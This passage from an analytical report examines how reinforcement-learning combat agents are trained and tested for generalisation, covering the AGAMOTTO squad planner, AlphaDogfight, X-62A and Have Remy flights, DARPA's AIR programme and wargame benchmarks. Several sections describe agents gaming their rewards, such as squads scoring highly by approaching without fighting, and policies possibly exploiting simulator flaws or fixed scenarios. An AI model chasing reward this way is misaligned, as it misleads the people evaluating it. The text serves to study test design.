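The laboratory combined this with a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that starts easy and approaches the full dogfight. An agent moved to the next task each time it reached the required win ratio. The laboratory used the curriculum to avoid *reward shaping*, the practice of giving small, frequent rewards for behaviour that an expert expects to help. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour nobody intended.

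Self-play of this kind assumes that both sides play by the same rules and that one side's gain is the other's loss. The organisers can guarantee both conditions in a simulated duel between identical aircraft, but a real enemy may have a different aircraft, or may sacrifice one to draw the defenders away from a more important target. The stored agents also discover only the tactics that work against one another.

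The ratings can also hide a weakness. The laboratory ranked its agents with Elo, the chess rating system, which reduces each player's skill to a single number. Suppose agent A beats B in 80 per cent of fights, B beats C in 80 per cent, and C beats A in 80 per cent. If they fight equally often, all three win half their fights and get the same rating. Testers cannot tell from that rating that A will usually lose to an enemy who fights like C. This is one reason they also train opponents specifically to exploit a frozen policy.

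### Generating harder scenarios

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes methods that automatically widen the ranges as the agent becomes more competent, instead of fixing them in advance. For example, a program might start with weights within 5 per cent of the normal value and move to 10 per cent once the policy succeeds in most episodes at the edge of the first range. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to handle a physical Rubik's Cube.

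*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes another approach, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one policy learns the task while a second learns to apply disturbances that make the first fail. The search for high-regret mazes, which corrected some of the cheese-seeking mice, is a method of the same kind.

Varied training also applies to agents built on language models. *AgentRobustBench* trains tool-using agents on examples with noisy text, temporary tool errors and irrelevant extra tools. For a military planning agent, the equivalents might be a garbled report and a map service that stops responding.

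A scenario generator can find the worst combination of wind, fuel and enemy position only within the space its designers defined, so it cannot introduce decoys if the simulator has none. It must also distinguish hard scenarios from impossible ones. No manoeuvre will defeat a missile launched from close enough, so a generator that looked only for failures would fill the training with hopeless cases. Choosing scenarios by regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the policy's own, avoids this in principle, because even the best result in a hopeless case is a failure. However, the program has to estimate that best result accurately.

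Making scenarios harder does not necessarily make them more ambiguous. Training against a faster enemy teaches a policy to react faster, but it doesn't prepare the policy for an enemy that turns and could be either retreating or setting a trap. Someone still has to decide how common retreats and traps should be in training. That requires an estimate of the enemy's habits, which a scenario generator cannot supply.

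### A new policy for each mission

AGAMOTTO, the US Army prototype that suggests plans to small-unit leaders, is designed to avoid the need for a broad policy by training on the actual terrain and the enemy position in the leader's orders. A different village would therefore get a different policy. Training must finish in time to be useful, so Corbett limited it to six hours, about as long as squads and platoons have to plan, and used a single off-the-shelf computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

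Early training attempts took more than eight hours. Running the simulator at 50 times normal speed brought the baseline down to 3.8 hours. Corbett then trained four variants, each with one change. One removed the "curiosity" bonus that encourages exploration, one lowered the learning rate, and one shortened the time horizon. The fourth removed the rewards for kills and losses within the squads but kept those for ending the fight, distance and collisions.

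| Version | Average reward, second half of training | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No kill or loss rewards | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mission was to destroy the enemy squad, but four of the five versions averaged no kills. All five still met the time limit, and their rewards levelled off, which is the usual sign that training has converged.

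The list of rewards suggests how a squad could score 8.66 with no kills or losses. Its only positive reward would be 0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy. An episode can last 5,000 decisions, so approaching alone can earn up to 10 points, and 8.66 points would take at least 4,330 approaching decisions. The quick attack worked through earlier, which destroyed all ten defenders and lost three soldiers, returned 8.4, so a long approach with no fighting can outscore a victory with losses. DeMay and colleagues describe this kind of side effect of reward shaping. It is also compatible with Corbett's own explanation that the policies probably settled early on routes that were better than their immediate alternatives but far from the best available.

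The version that did kill had the second-lowest reward. Its total is not strictly comparable with the others, because its reward did not count kills or casualties. Counting them would make only a small difference, since at the listed values one kill and half a loss would add 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, for a total of 2.24. Choosing a policy by total reward would still have rejected the only one that fought with any effect, though even that one killed only about a tenth of the enemy squad.

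Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to produce plans in the time available. He proposes using the leader's own plan as a starting example, possibly with advantage-weighted actor-critic, a method that imitates the example's actions and weights each by $e^{A/\lambda}$. $A$ is the action's *advantage*, an estimate of how much better it is than the policy's usual choice, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With $\lambda = 1$, actions with advantages of 1 and −1 get about 2.7 and 0.37 times the weight of an average action, respectively. Corbett has not yet tested this proposal. It could greatly reduce aimless exploration, but training that starts from the leader's plan is more likely to refine the plan than to expose a wrong assumption about where the enemy is.

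A policy trained afresh for each mission does not have to generalise to new villages, but the training procedure does, and Corbett has tried it in only one. The unit would have about two of the six hours to check each new policy. If the enemy had moved since the leader's orders, the mission would already differ from the training. The simulator also limits what a plan can include, because its soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead.

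### Failing to learn and failing to transfer

AGAMOTTO's results provide little evidence about generalisation in the usual sense, because the squads never mastered the one situation they trained on. Failure to learn a task is easily confused with failure to generalise, as an undergraduate thesis on close-quarters combat shows. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Model Realistic Enemy Behavior for Advancing Tactical Training*, Liles (2025) trained agents to hide from a scripted "breacher", an intruder who searches for them. An agent gained 0.0005 points for each step it stayed undetected and another 0.0005 if it could also see the breacher, so the maximum over a full 2,000-step episode was 2 points. Detection ended the episode and subtracted 1 point.

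In a single room, the agent learned to avoid detection within about 250,000 training steps. It then gradually learned a tactic nobody had programmed, standing just outside the breacher's field of view while keeping the breacher in its own, and reached about 1.5 points. Liles next used the same rewards and learning algorithm in a building with several rooms, where the breacher patrolled at random. After two million steps, the agent's average score was −0.24, and it wandered near its starting point and showed no strategy.

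Liles calls this "brittle generalization", but the agents for the room and the building were each trained from scratch, so no learned skill could transfer from one to the other. The experiment shows that the same training method worked on a small task and failed on a larger one.

To test transfer, a tester would freeze the successful single-room policy and run it in the building. If it scored badly, the tester would also need a second policy that had trained successfully in the building, to show that the task could be learned with those observations and rewards. Without that comparison, the poor score would not be good evidence that the skill had failed to carry over.

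The two failures also call for different remedies. A policy that masters its training but fails elsewhere needs more varied training. Liles's building agent first needed a way to make progress in training. It had no memory, so it could not work out where the breacher was heading, and detection often came before it could discover anything useful. Liles suggests adding memory, exploration bonuses and human guidance. More varied buildings would probably have made learning harder. The fully learned wargame agent that lost heavily to Black and Darken's scripted opponent had also not yet learned its training task, although their hybrid had.

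### AlphaDogfight and the first flights of the X-62A

Learned policies first clearly mastered their task in simulated air combat. DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether AI agents could learn close-range dogfighting, and eight teams entered. In the final in August 2020, an agent called Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. Falco then won all five fights against an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls.

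Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that Falco had trained for about five weeks on at least four billion examples. Its opponents were a league of 102 agents with different rewards, network designs and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said this variety enabled Falco to beat every opponent, including the human. The result partly supports him. Banger's flying was not in the training, so Falco had generalised to a new opponent, though the rules and physics stayed the same.

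Those rules suited the agent. Falco received perfect information about both aircraft, including the enemy's exact position and movement. The organisers designed Banger's headset display to match this information, but Falco could turn it directly into precise control commands about ten times a second. To score, an aircraft had to keep its opponent within a one-degree cone 3,000 feet long, so neither side had to decide when to fire. Both aircraft also routinely broke the training rules that keep real pilots 500 feet apart and limit shots from head-on angles. Banger said that following the training rules builds habits, which the agent could exploit.

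Banger could adapt during the trials, but the rules did not allow any agent to learn during the events. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to take the combat down to the minimum permitted altitude. This tested a weakness that Heron's developers had worked on before the final, because its earlier agents had hit that floor in almost half of their defensive situations. Banger lasted longer than in the earlier fights but still lost. According to Aviation Week, DARPA's Tim Grayson said the agency chose dogfighting because it was "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well".

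The follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew it against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager at the time, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". That month, agents from a separate Air Force Research Laboratory programme also flew the X-62A in beyond-visual-range engagements against a simulated opponent, according to The Aviationist.

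In 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A flew against crewed F-16s instead of simulated opponents. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

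The software changes show that the team could find and correct problems quickly, which was one purpose of the flights. They also mean that the system flown at the end of the series was different from the one first moved from simulation to the aircraft. Kohler does not separate changes to the learned policies from changes to the software around them, and gives no score for the dogfights. The series is good evidence that learned agents can fly a fighter safely at close quarters with a pilot ready to take over, but much weaker evidence that a policy left unchanged after training wins as often in the air as it does in simulation.

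### Have Remy

Have Remy, a 2025 US Air Force project, focused on the move from simulation to flight. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works on agents that manoeuvre an aircraft away from incoming missiles. Lockheed Martin disclosed the project in February 2026, and several participants later described it to Aerospace America.

Lockheed Martin's engineers developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised simulations. Training took hours and covered billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The best agents moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium- and then a high-fidelity one. At the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer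 on the project, said the hope was that real-world dynamics would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations" from training. Domain randomisation in robotics relies on the same assumption.

The team selected at least five agents for about six flights in the X-62A in autumn 2025. A two-person crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed control to the agent, which then reacted to a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points, each a planned trial under set conditions.

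Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly flew as expected, for example by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling, or by weaving from side to side. At times they tried to evade missiles in ways a fighter pilot would not recognise as standard. In one case, an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose away, so that the crew floated out of their seats. Pilots usually prefer to bank into a turn and pull, partly because the human body tolerates those forces better. The agent's manoeuvre might be a useful tactic that pilots avoid for their own comfort, or it might equally exploit a flaw in the simulated missile. Wang recalled the sensation but did not report whether the missile missed.

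Wang, Wu and Lockheed Martin's Matthew Beard all stressed that the project did not aim to evade every missile, and that some scenarios offered no escape. They wanted to know whether the training method let agents transfer from simulation to a real aircraft, and all three agreed that it did. By this criterion, an agent that was hit in flight just as it had been in the simulator would count as a success. That suits a project about training methods, but it does not support a claim that the agents protect aircraft. Skunk Works' general manager, OJ Sanchez, came closer to such a claim in February, when he told reporters that the aircraft had responded appropriately "to keep the pilot alive" (Defense One, 2026).

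The flights tested the aircraft's handling with real wind, engine response and control delays, but the missile was still simulated. If, for example, the simulated missile could not turn as tightly as a real one, and training used the same model, the agents would have learned to escape a weaker missile and the flights would not have exposed the error. Real evasion also involves flares, decoys and jamming, as The Aviationist points out, but the participants described only manoeuvres.

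The total of 100 test points is also hard to interpret. That is about 20 for each of the five agents, under varying scenarios. Lockheed Martin says its engineers could write and test an update within hours and install it on the aircraft in the field. The Aviationist found it unclear whether the flights alternated with further training or followed a single path. Any one frozen policy could therefore have flown well under 20 test points. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants gave a rate of successful evasion or a figure for how closely flight had to match simulation.

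### Real sensors and the AIR programme

Brigadier General James Valpiani told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the agents in DARPA's X-62A tests had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. Perfect information removes one of the main sources of ambiguity, because a policy that receives the enemy's exact position never has to classify a faint signal as an aircraft, a decoy or noise.

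Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) describes a test in which an infrared sensor pod on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which steered the aircraft into position for an intercept. The agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. This shows that a learned agent can work with real sensor data, including whatever noise and gaps the sensor produced. The announcement does not give the number of failed attempts or describe any effort by the T-38 to deceive the sensor, so it is weak evidence about how the agent would handle ambiguous contacts.

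DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, or AIR, aims to produce agents for beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. Most learning research in this field still covers one-against-one fights, as Dantas and colleagues observe. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier programmes avoided: integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge of both sides, and deception. The programme also aims to build fast simulation models that represent their own uncertainty and improve as more data arrive. Such models could address a weakness of ordinary randomisation, where developers often have to guess the ranges.

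AIR is still at an early stage. DARPA announced the first flight under AI control in July 2026, after just over three years of work on the equipment for its F-16s and on training agents in simulation. A test pilot took off, handed over to the agent and took back control to land. The equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA has invested more than $132 million and declined to identify the contractors that built the agents.

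The July flight gave evidence that the aircraft and the control system work together, but not that the agents can fight. The planned tests start with dogfights and continue with one-against-one engagements at growing distances, first within visual range and then beyond it. Two-against-two and four-against-four engagements follow. Valpiani said that new human pilots need perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who succeeded Valpiani as programme manager, confirmed the planned move from single aircraft to groups.

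The agents will eventually also face electronic warfare. They will then have to act on the same incomplete sensor data as human pilots while an opponent tries to make that data misleading.

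## Stating the claim and testing it on scenarios kept out of training

The claim that a combat agent "copes with electronic warfare" is too vague for any test to refute. If the agent loses under heavy jamming, its developers can reply that they meant light jamming, or that a human pilot would have lost too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a general problem, because requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. It gives the example of a robot arm that must not touch objects but must pick up a tool, so it cannot meet both requirements.

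### Turning "it generalises" into a testable claim

Suppose developers have trained a policy to command a company of soldiers in simulated attacks on towns, always against a scripted enemy that defends in place. They claim that the policy generalises. A version of this claim that a test could refute has five parts, shown here with invented figures.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Company attacks with six to nine units a side, in temperate country, by day or night, with drone pictures up to five minutes old |
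| Kind of novelty | Terrain, forces, enemy weapon, enemy tactic, objective or sensor condition absent from training |
| Measure of success | Achieves the objective within two hours and keeps two-thirds of its force, in at least 45% of scenarios of each kind |
| Worst tolerable action | Never fires on a friendly unit |
| Comparator | Succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than the current scripted agent in the same scenarios |

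The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which the developers claim the system works. A claim that the system generalises concerns the part of the envelope that training did not cover. A defeat outside the envelope does not refute the claim, so the developers could rescue almost any claim by shrinking the envelope after a bad result. They therefore need to write the envelope down before the test.

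Testers of a policy trained by reinforcement learning should measure the result that a commander wants and calculate it separately from the reward. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the reward function "the natural metric for model performance", on the grounds that any better metric would also make a better reward. This would be right if designers wrote rewards only to describe success, but they also add small rewards to help training along, and AGAMOTTO's squads could earn 8.66 points without killing anyone. In the same guidebook, the department warns that the wrong metric can do more harm than none. Its example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless.

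An average success rate can also be high despite a few disastrous actions, so the claim needs a limit on the worst of them. Developers can enforce some limits directly. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, describe a policy that commands companies in a simulated battalion for the German armed forces. They first tried to keep the companies to an assigned plan with rewards and penalties. When that failed, they blocked every action that departed from the plan. This works only if the software can recognise the forbidden action. It won't stop a policy from firing on a friendly unit that its display shows as hostile. The claim in the table therefore depends on the unit's true identity, which the simulator always records.

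The comparator shows whether a scenario was hard or the policy was weak. Sun and Tan's scripted baseline, for example, showed that the F-22 was probably an easier aircraft to win with. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also suggests using established standards of human performance as a baseline, but accepts that these may not exist for every task. The comparator should face the same scenarios as the policy and have the same information.

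### Six kinds of novelty

A policy can perform well under one kind of change and badly under another, so a single score for "new situations" is hard to interpret. For the attack policy, the terrain might be marshland when the policy was trained on farmland and woods, the force mix might have engineers in place of tanks, or the enemy might have a weapon with twice the usual range. The enemy might also use a new tactic, such as giving up the town and counter-attacking. The objective might be to hold a bridge instead of taking a town, or degraded sensors might mean that drone pictures arrive late or not at all.

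These changes cause different kinds of failure. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS and later has to fly where GPS is unavailable. Its task is the same but it has lost information, and another navigation sensor could help. Another example is a ground vehicle designed for American roads that has to drive in the United Kingdom. Its sensors may work perfectly, but keeping to the right is now dangerous. Training on British roads might help, but more sensors would not.

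Before running a test, the tester should check that the policy can detect the change. If the attack policy's observations do not include its objective, it will attack the town even when the order is to hold the bridge, and the tester can predict this without simulating any battles. The tester should also confirm from the training records that the change is new, because a developer who randomised the simulator widely may have included marshland without mentioning it.

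It helps to start by changing one condition at a time. If a policy loses in a marsh, against a new weapon and with delayed drone images, any of the three might have caused the failure. Combinations still need testing because real operations rarely change only one condition, but their results are easier to explain once the effect of each single change has been measured.

### Scoring scenarios with no single right answer

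An ambiguous scenario creates a different difficulty, because competent officers with the same information may choose different actions, and the outcome does not show who was right. For example, the two enemy fighters that turn away may be retreating or setting a trap. If the scenario's author has written a retreat, pursuit will succeed, and a tester who scores only the outcome will reward a policy that would also have flown into the trap.

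The tester can run both endings from the same radar picture and report the policy's result in each. This exposes the gamble, but someone still has to decide how much weight each ending deserves. A panel of experienced officers can provide a second measure, as follows:

1. Each officer works alone and receives exactly the information that the policy will receive.
2. The officer estimates how likely each reading of the situation is.
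3. The officer marks every available action as acceptable or unacceptable, and names the best one.
4. The tester records all the answers, including the disagreements, before running the policy.

Suppose ten officers consider the two fighters. Five think shadowing them at a distance is best, four prefer turning back and one prefers pursuit. When asked which actions are acceptable, nine accept shadowing, eight turning back and three pursuit. Scoring each action by the share of officers who accept it gives shadowing 0.9, turning back 0.8 and pursuit 0.3. This describes the panel's views much better than treating the most popular choice as the right answer, which would give turning back zero, the same as pursuit.

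The disagreement also shows how much agreement to expect from a policy. Two officers picked at random from this panel name the same best action only about 36 per cent of the time, since $(5 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/(10 \times 9) \approx 0.36$. Requiring a policy to match an individual officer's first choice 90 per cent of the time would be unreasonable.

The officers' probability estimates help to explain why they disagree. If some put the chance of a trap at 20 per cent and others at 70, they read the evidence differently, and better intelligence might bring their estimates closer. If they all say about 50 per cent but still choose different actions, they disagree about what an aircraft is worth or how much the escape of two enemy fighters matters. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, that is a difference of judgement rather than prediction. A commander has to settle it, and the test team should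 not settle it implicitly through its choice of scoring rule.

A useful follow-up test changes only the stakes. For example, the radar picture could stay the same while the orders are rewritten so that the policy's aircraft is the last one protecting a tanker. If the panel's preferred action changes and the policy's action does not, the policy probably does not account for the consequences of a mistake, provided its observations include the orders.

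Panel members can all make the same mistake, because officers who learned the same doctrine may share a bad habit, as the Patriot crews shared their trust in the system. The Department of Defense also cautions that standards that need expert interpretation may make evaluations less consistent. Testers should therefore report the panel's scores alongside the outcomes of both endings rather than combine them into one number.

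### Four datasets and who may see them

Even a good scenario is of little use as a test if the developers have already tuned the policy on it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) addresses this by separating data into four datasets. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, but its scheme is easy to adapt by treating each scenario as an item of data.

1. Developers use the *training* set to train the model. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance.
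2. The *validation* set comes from the same population. Developers use it to check progress and to adjust settings such as the learning rate.
3. The *test* set may come from that population too. Developers and testers share it, and use it to assess the model once training is complete.
4. The *independent test* set has no item in common with the other three, and the testers do not share it with the developers.

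A shared test set can lose its value when developers use it to choose between versions of a policy, even if they do not cheat. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, on the same 100 scenarios. Luck will typically move each score up or down by about 5 points. If luck affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will score about 59 per cent on average. The developers will naturally choose that version and report its score, but its expected score on new scenarios is still 50 per cent. An independent test set avoids this error only if its results do not influence which version the developers choose.

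To test novelty, the independent set needs new kinds of examples as well as secrecy. Keeping 200 contacts from the air-defence archive secret would not have helped to distinguish the corridor policy from the speed policy. The Department of Defense therefore requires the independent set to take account of familiar data and include new, out-of-distribution examples. The set must also represent real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

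This requirement conflicts with a common way of making test sets. The Department of Defense describes it in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems: set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, perhaps split that portion again to give outside testers a share, and check that the portions are statistically similar. A test set made this way is good for detecting memorisation, but it cannot contain many new situations because it closely resembles the training data. Testers therefore need both a random portion of the familiar data and a separate collection of scenarios written to differ from it.

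Evaluators should also report results for familiar and new scenarios separately. If a policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 900 familiar scenarios and 30 per cent of 100 new ones, the combined figure is a reassuring 75 per cent, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the policy fails in most of the new scenarios.

With a simulator, testers have to withhold the marsh map, the enemy's new tactic or the new weapon itself. Keeping a few thousand random seeds secret does little, because developers who have the scenario generator can train on as many fresh scenarios as they like. Withholding scenarios is harder still for planners built on language models. The manual allows independent sets to use existing defence planning scenarios, but a model may have been trained on public versions or discussions of these, so newly written scenarios are safer.

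The Department of Defense makes operational testers responsible for withholding the independent set of test scenarios, working with a "trusted agent" whom the programme manager helps to appoint. It also expects the set to grow over time. Replacing scenarios matters as much as adding them, because a scenario is no longer independent once developers have studied a failure in it and corrected the policy.

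### How much a set of scenarios covers

Even a secret test set with many new scenarios may cover only a small part of the range of conditions in which a system could operate. The Department of Defense points out that repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much results vary, but not how the system performs under other conditions. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces.

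A much smaller example already rules out exhaustive testing. Describe each attack on a town by ten factors: terrain, weather, light, own forces, enemy forces, enemy weapon, enemy tactic, objective, sensor condition and communications. Give each factor four levels, such as farmland, woods, marsh and city for terrain. The number of different scenarios is

$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

At one minute per simulated battle, running each of them once would take about two years.

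Testing every *pair* of settings takes far fewer battles. Ten factors form $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ pairs, and each pair has $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of levels, so there are $45 \times 16 = 720$ pairs of settings. Each battle sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of these at once. For example, a night attack through a marsh in fog covers night with marsh, night with fog and marsh with fog. At least 16 battles are needed, because terrain and weather alone have 16 combinations. *The Combinatorial Explosion*, a software-testing tutorial, reports that about 30 tests are enough to cover every pair for fifteen factors with four levels each. The same tests still cover every pair among ten factors if the other five are ignored, so a few dozen well-chosen battles are enough.

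The case for this shortcut comes from research on software faults. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most failures and that nearly all involve no more than six. For example, a program might fail only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Testing all pairs would find that fault, but NIST warns that pairs are not enough. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a fault that appeared only with a particular combination of four factors: dose given, days elapsed, pump time and battery state.

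Ten factors with four levels each have 7,680 possible combinations of three settings and 53,760 of four. Thirty battles can include at most 3,600 (47 per cent) of the three-setting combinations and 6,300 (12 per cent) of the four-setting combinations. *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, uses an illustrative distribution in which 60 per cent of faults depend on a single factor, 25 per cent on two factors together, 10 per cent on three and 5 per cent on four. If faults follow that distribution and are spread evenly over the possible combinations, the 30 battles would trigger at most about 90 per cent of them.

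The invented air-defence archive shows how serious the remaining faults can be. It contains every pair of settings for signal, corridor and speed, because the contacts that answered the signal included fast and slow aircraft both inside and outside the corridor. It lacks only two combinations of all three settings, those of the stray helicopter and the returning jet, and these led a policy to shoot down the wrong aircraft.

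A conventional program with a fault in one branch usually fails whenever it reaches that branch, but a learned policy may win six fights in ten under the same conditions, so one battle per pair of factor levels reveals little about its success rate. A policy might also handle starting distances of 20 and 40 miles but fail at 31, which a test using only four chosen distances would miss. To find such failures, the Department of Defense recommends automated searches for regions where a system's output changes rapidly. Pairwise testing works best as a broad first pass, followed by tests of larger combinations of the most dangerous factors and a closer search wherever results change sharply.

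Testers can also measure the coverage of existing scenarios. NIST examined a spacecraft's test set with 82 variables and found that it covered every combination of values for 82 per cent of the pairs of variables. Applying the same count to a policy's training records would identify combinations that training never included, which are good candidates for the independent set.

### One evaluation read closely

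Black and Darken's wargame experiment shows how much the choice of test scenarios matters. Their simulator, Atlatl, generates battles on a ten-by-ten hexagon board, with six or nine units a side and one or two cities to capture. For each of five random seeds, it generated ten starting scenarios and cycled through them throughout ten million training steps. The 100,000 test games per seed used the same scenarios and scripted opponent as training.

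The table gives the average scores of the script, the fully learned agent (the "pure learner") and the hybrid, in which a learned manager directs scripted units. Positive scores favour the agent under test.

| Seed | Script | Pure learner | Hybrid | Hybrid's lead over script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 | 712.0 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 | 734.8 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 | 418.3 |
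| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 | 130.5 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 | 230.2 |
| Mean | 44.8 | −603.4 | 490.0 | 445.2 |

Black and Darken report an overall mean of −0.9 for the script, but its five per-seed scores average about 45. The other two reported means match the averages of their per-seed scores. Using 45 leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces the hybrid's average lead over the script from about 491 points to 445.

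In the scripted games the same script played both sides, so a score far from zero suggests that the starting positions favoured one side. Seed 5 gave the agent under test an advantage of about 263 points, and seed 4 a disadvantage of about 117. The hybrid's weakest result, 13 points on seed 4, is better than it looks, because it was about 130 points above the script's score from the same positions. On seed 5 the hybrid scored 493, but the starting advantage accounted for more than half of that.

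The hybrid outperformed the script on all five seeds, but it was tested only on scenarios from its training. Black and Darken's games therefore do not test their claim that it can adapt to "changing conditions and unforeseen challenges". The manager had trained many times on all ten starting scenarios, and against the same opponent. Playing 100,000 games measures performance on those ten scenarios very precisely, but does not measure performance on new ones.

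Black and Darken could have done a first held-out test without further training by running each of their five managers on the four sets of scenarios from the other seeds. That would give 20 held-out results to compare with the five they reported. Suppose the manager from seed 1 led the script by 712 points on its own scenarios but by only 200 on average on the others. Most of its lead would then depend on having trained on those scenarios. If it still led by 650, the evidence for a general skill would be much stronger. Comparing leads instead of raw scores would account for differences in starting advantage.

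Those 20 results would still cover only small boards, familiar units and the same enemy script. The hybrid's manager receives a summary of the board on a seven-by-seven grid, whatever the board's real size, so testers could make the test harder by using a larger board, without changing the network. They could also replace the enemy script, which chooses targets at random from the units within range, with one that concentrates its fire. If the hybrid's lead then disappeared, that would suggest the manager had learned to exploit how one enemy script behaves.

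### What game benchmarks found about repeated scenarios

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) had already measured the effect of repeated scenarios in video games. Their paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program generates each level. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

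In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave the agents a fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, which created "an illusion of meaningful progress". Randomising the order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games.

Ten recurring wargame scenarios are very few by this standard, but the Procgen figures do not prove that Black and Darken's manager memorised its boards. The manager had a simplified view of the board, and the script's random choice of targets made each game slightly different. The Procgen figures are still a good reason to run the held-out test. In 2023, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* still described significant generalisation gaps in all 16 Procgen games when researchers trained agents with standard algorithms on 200 or 500 levels.

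The test levels in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) came from the same generators as the training levels, so even a small gap between training and test performance would have shown only that an agent could handle new versions of a familiar game. The organisers of a 2020 competition set a broader test by creating four extra games and keeping them back to evaluate the entries, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). The military equivalent is to withhold a whole type of operation as well as individual scenarios.

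A benchmark can also be so repetitive that a policy needs almost no information about the situation to succeed. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, studied a popular set of 14 small battles in the game StarCraft II, where each unit has its own learned policy. They trained policies that received only the unit's identity and the time step. In several battles these policies won about as often as policies with normal observations, and they learned to play well in all but four. Each battle always had the same units and starting positions, so a fixed sequence of actions was often enough.

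Ellis and colleagues then randomised the teams and starting positions, and used more realistic sight and attack ranges. The blind policies failed on every map. The test still drew units with the same probabilities as training, so it measured interpolation. In a harder variant, only the first unit to spot an enemy could keep seeing it. Policies that had nearly solved some of these battles with normal sighting struggled to achieve even modest results in this variant, which suggests that success with shared information is poor evidence of success without it.

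Military testers could use the blind policy as an easy check on their own scenarios. Black and Darken's ten boards would need a slightly different version, because a manager might use the board only to identify which of the ten it was on. Testers could train a manager that receives the opening position and the turn number but no information about what happens afterwards. If it scored close to 490, the original score would be no evidence that the hybrid responds to events.

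More recent combat studies differ in how much they use held-out testing. Sun and Tan used it in 2026, with four unfamiliar aircraft. Möbius and colleagues report their battalion policy's success at each of 14 training levels, from a single attacker with no opposition to seven units a side, and leave unseen environments to future work. Their purpose is to find weaknesses in operational plans, but if the policy carrying out a plan handles unfamiliar ground badly, it may cause a sound plan to fail in the simulator.

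### Gaps by kind of novelty

The table shows invented results for the attack policy described at the start. Each row covers 500 battles with one frozen version of the policy, and the gaps are relative to the first row.

| Situation | Policy, success (%) | Gap (points) | Script, success (%) | Policy's lead (points) | Battles with fire on friendly units |
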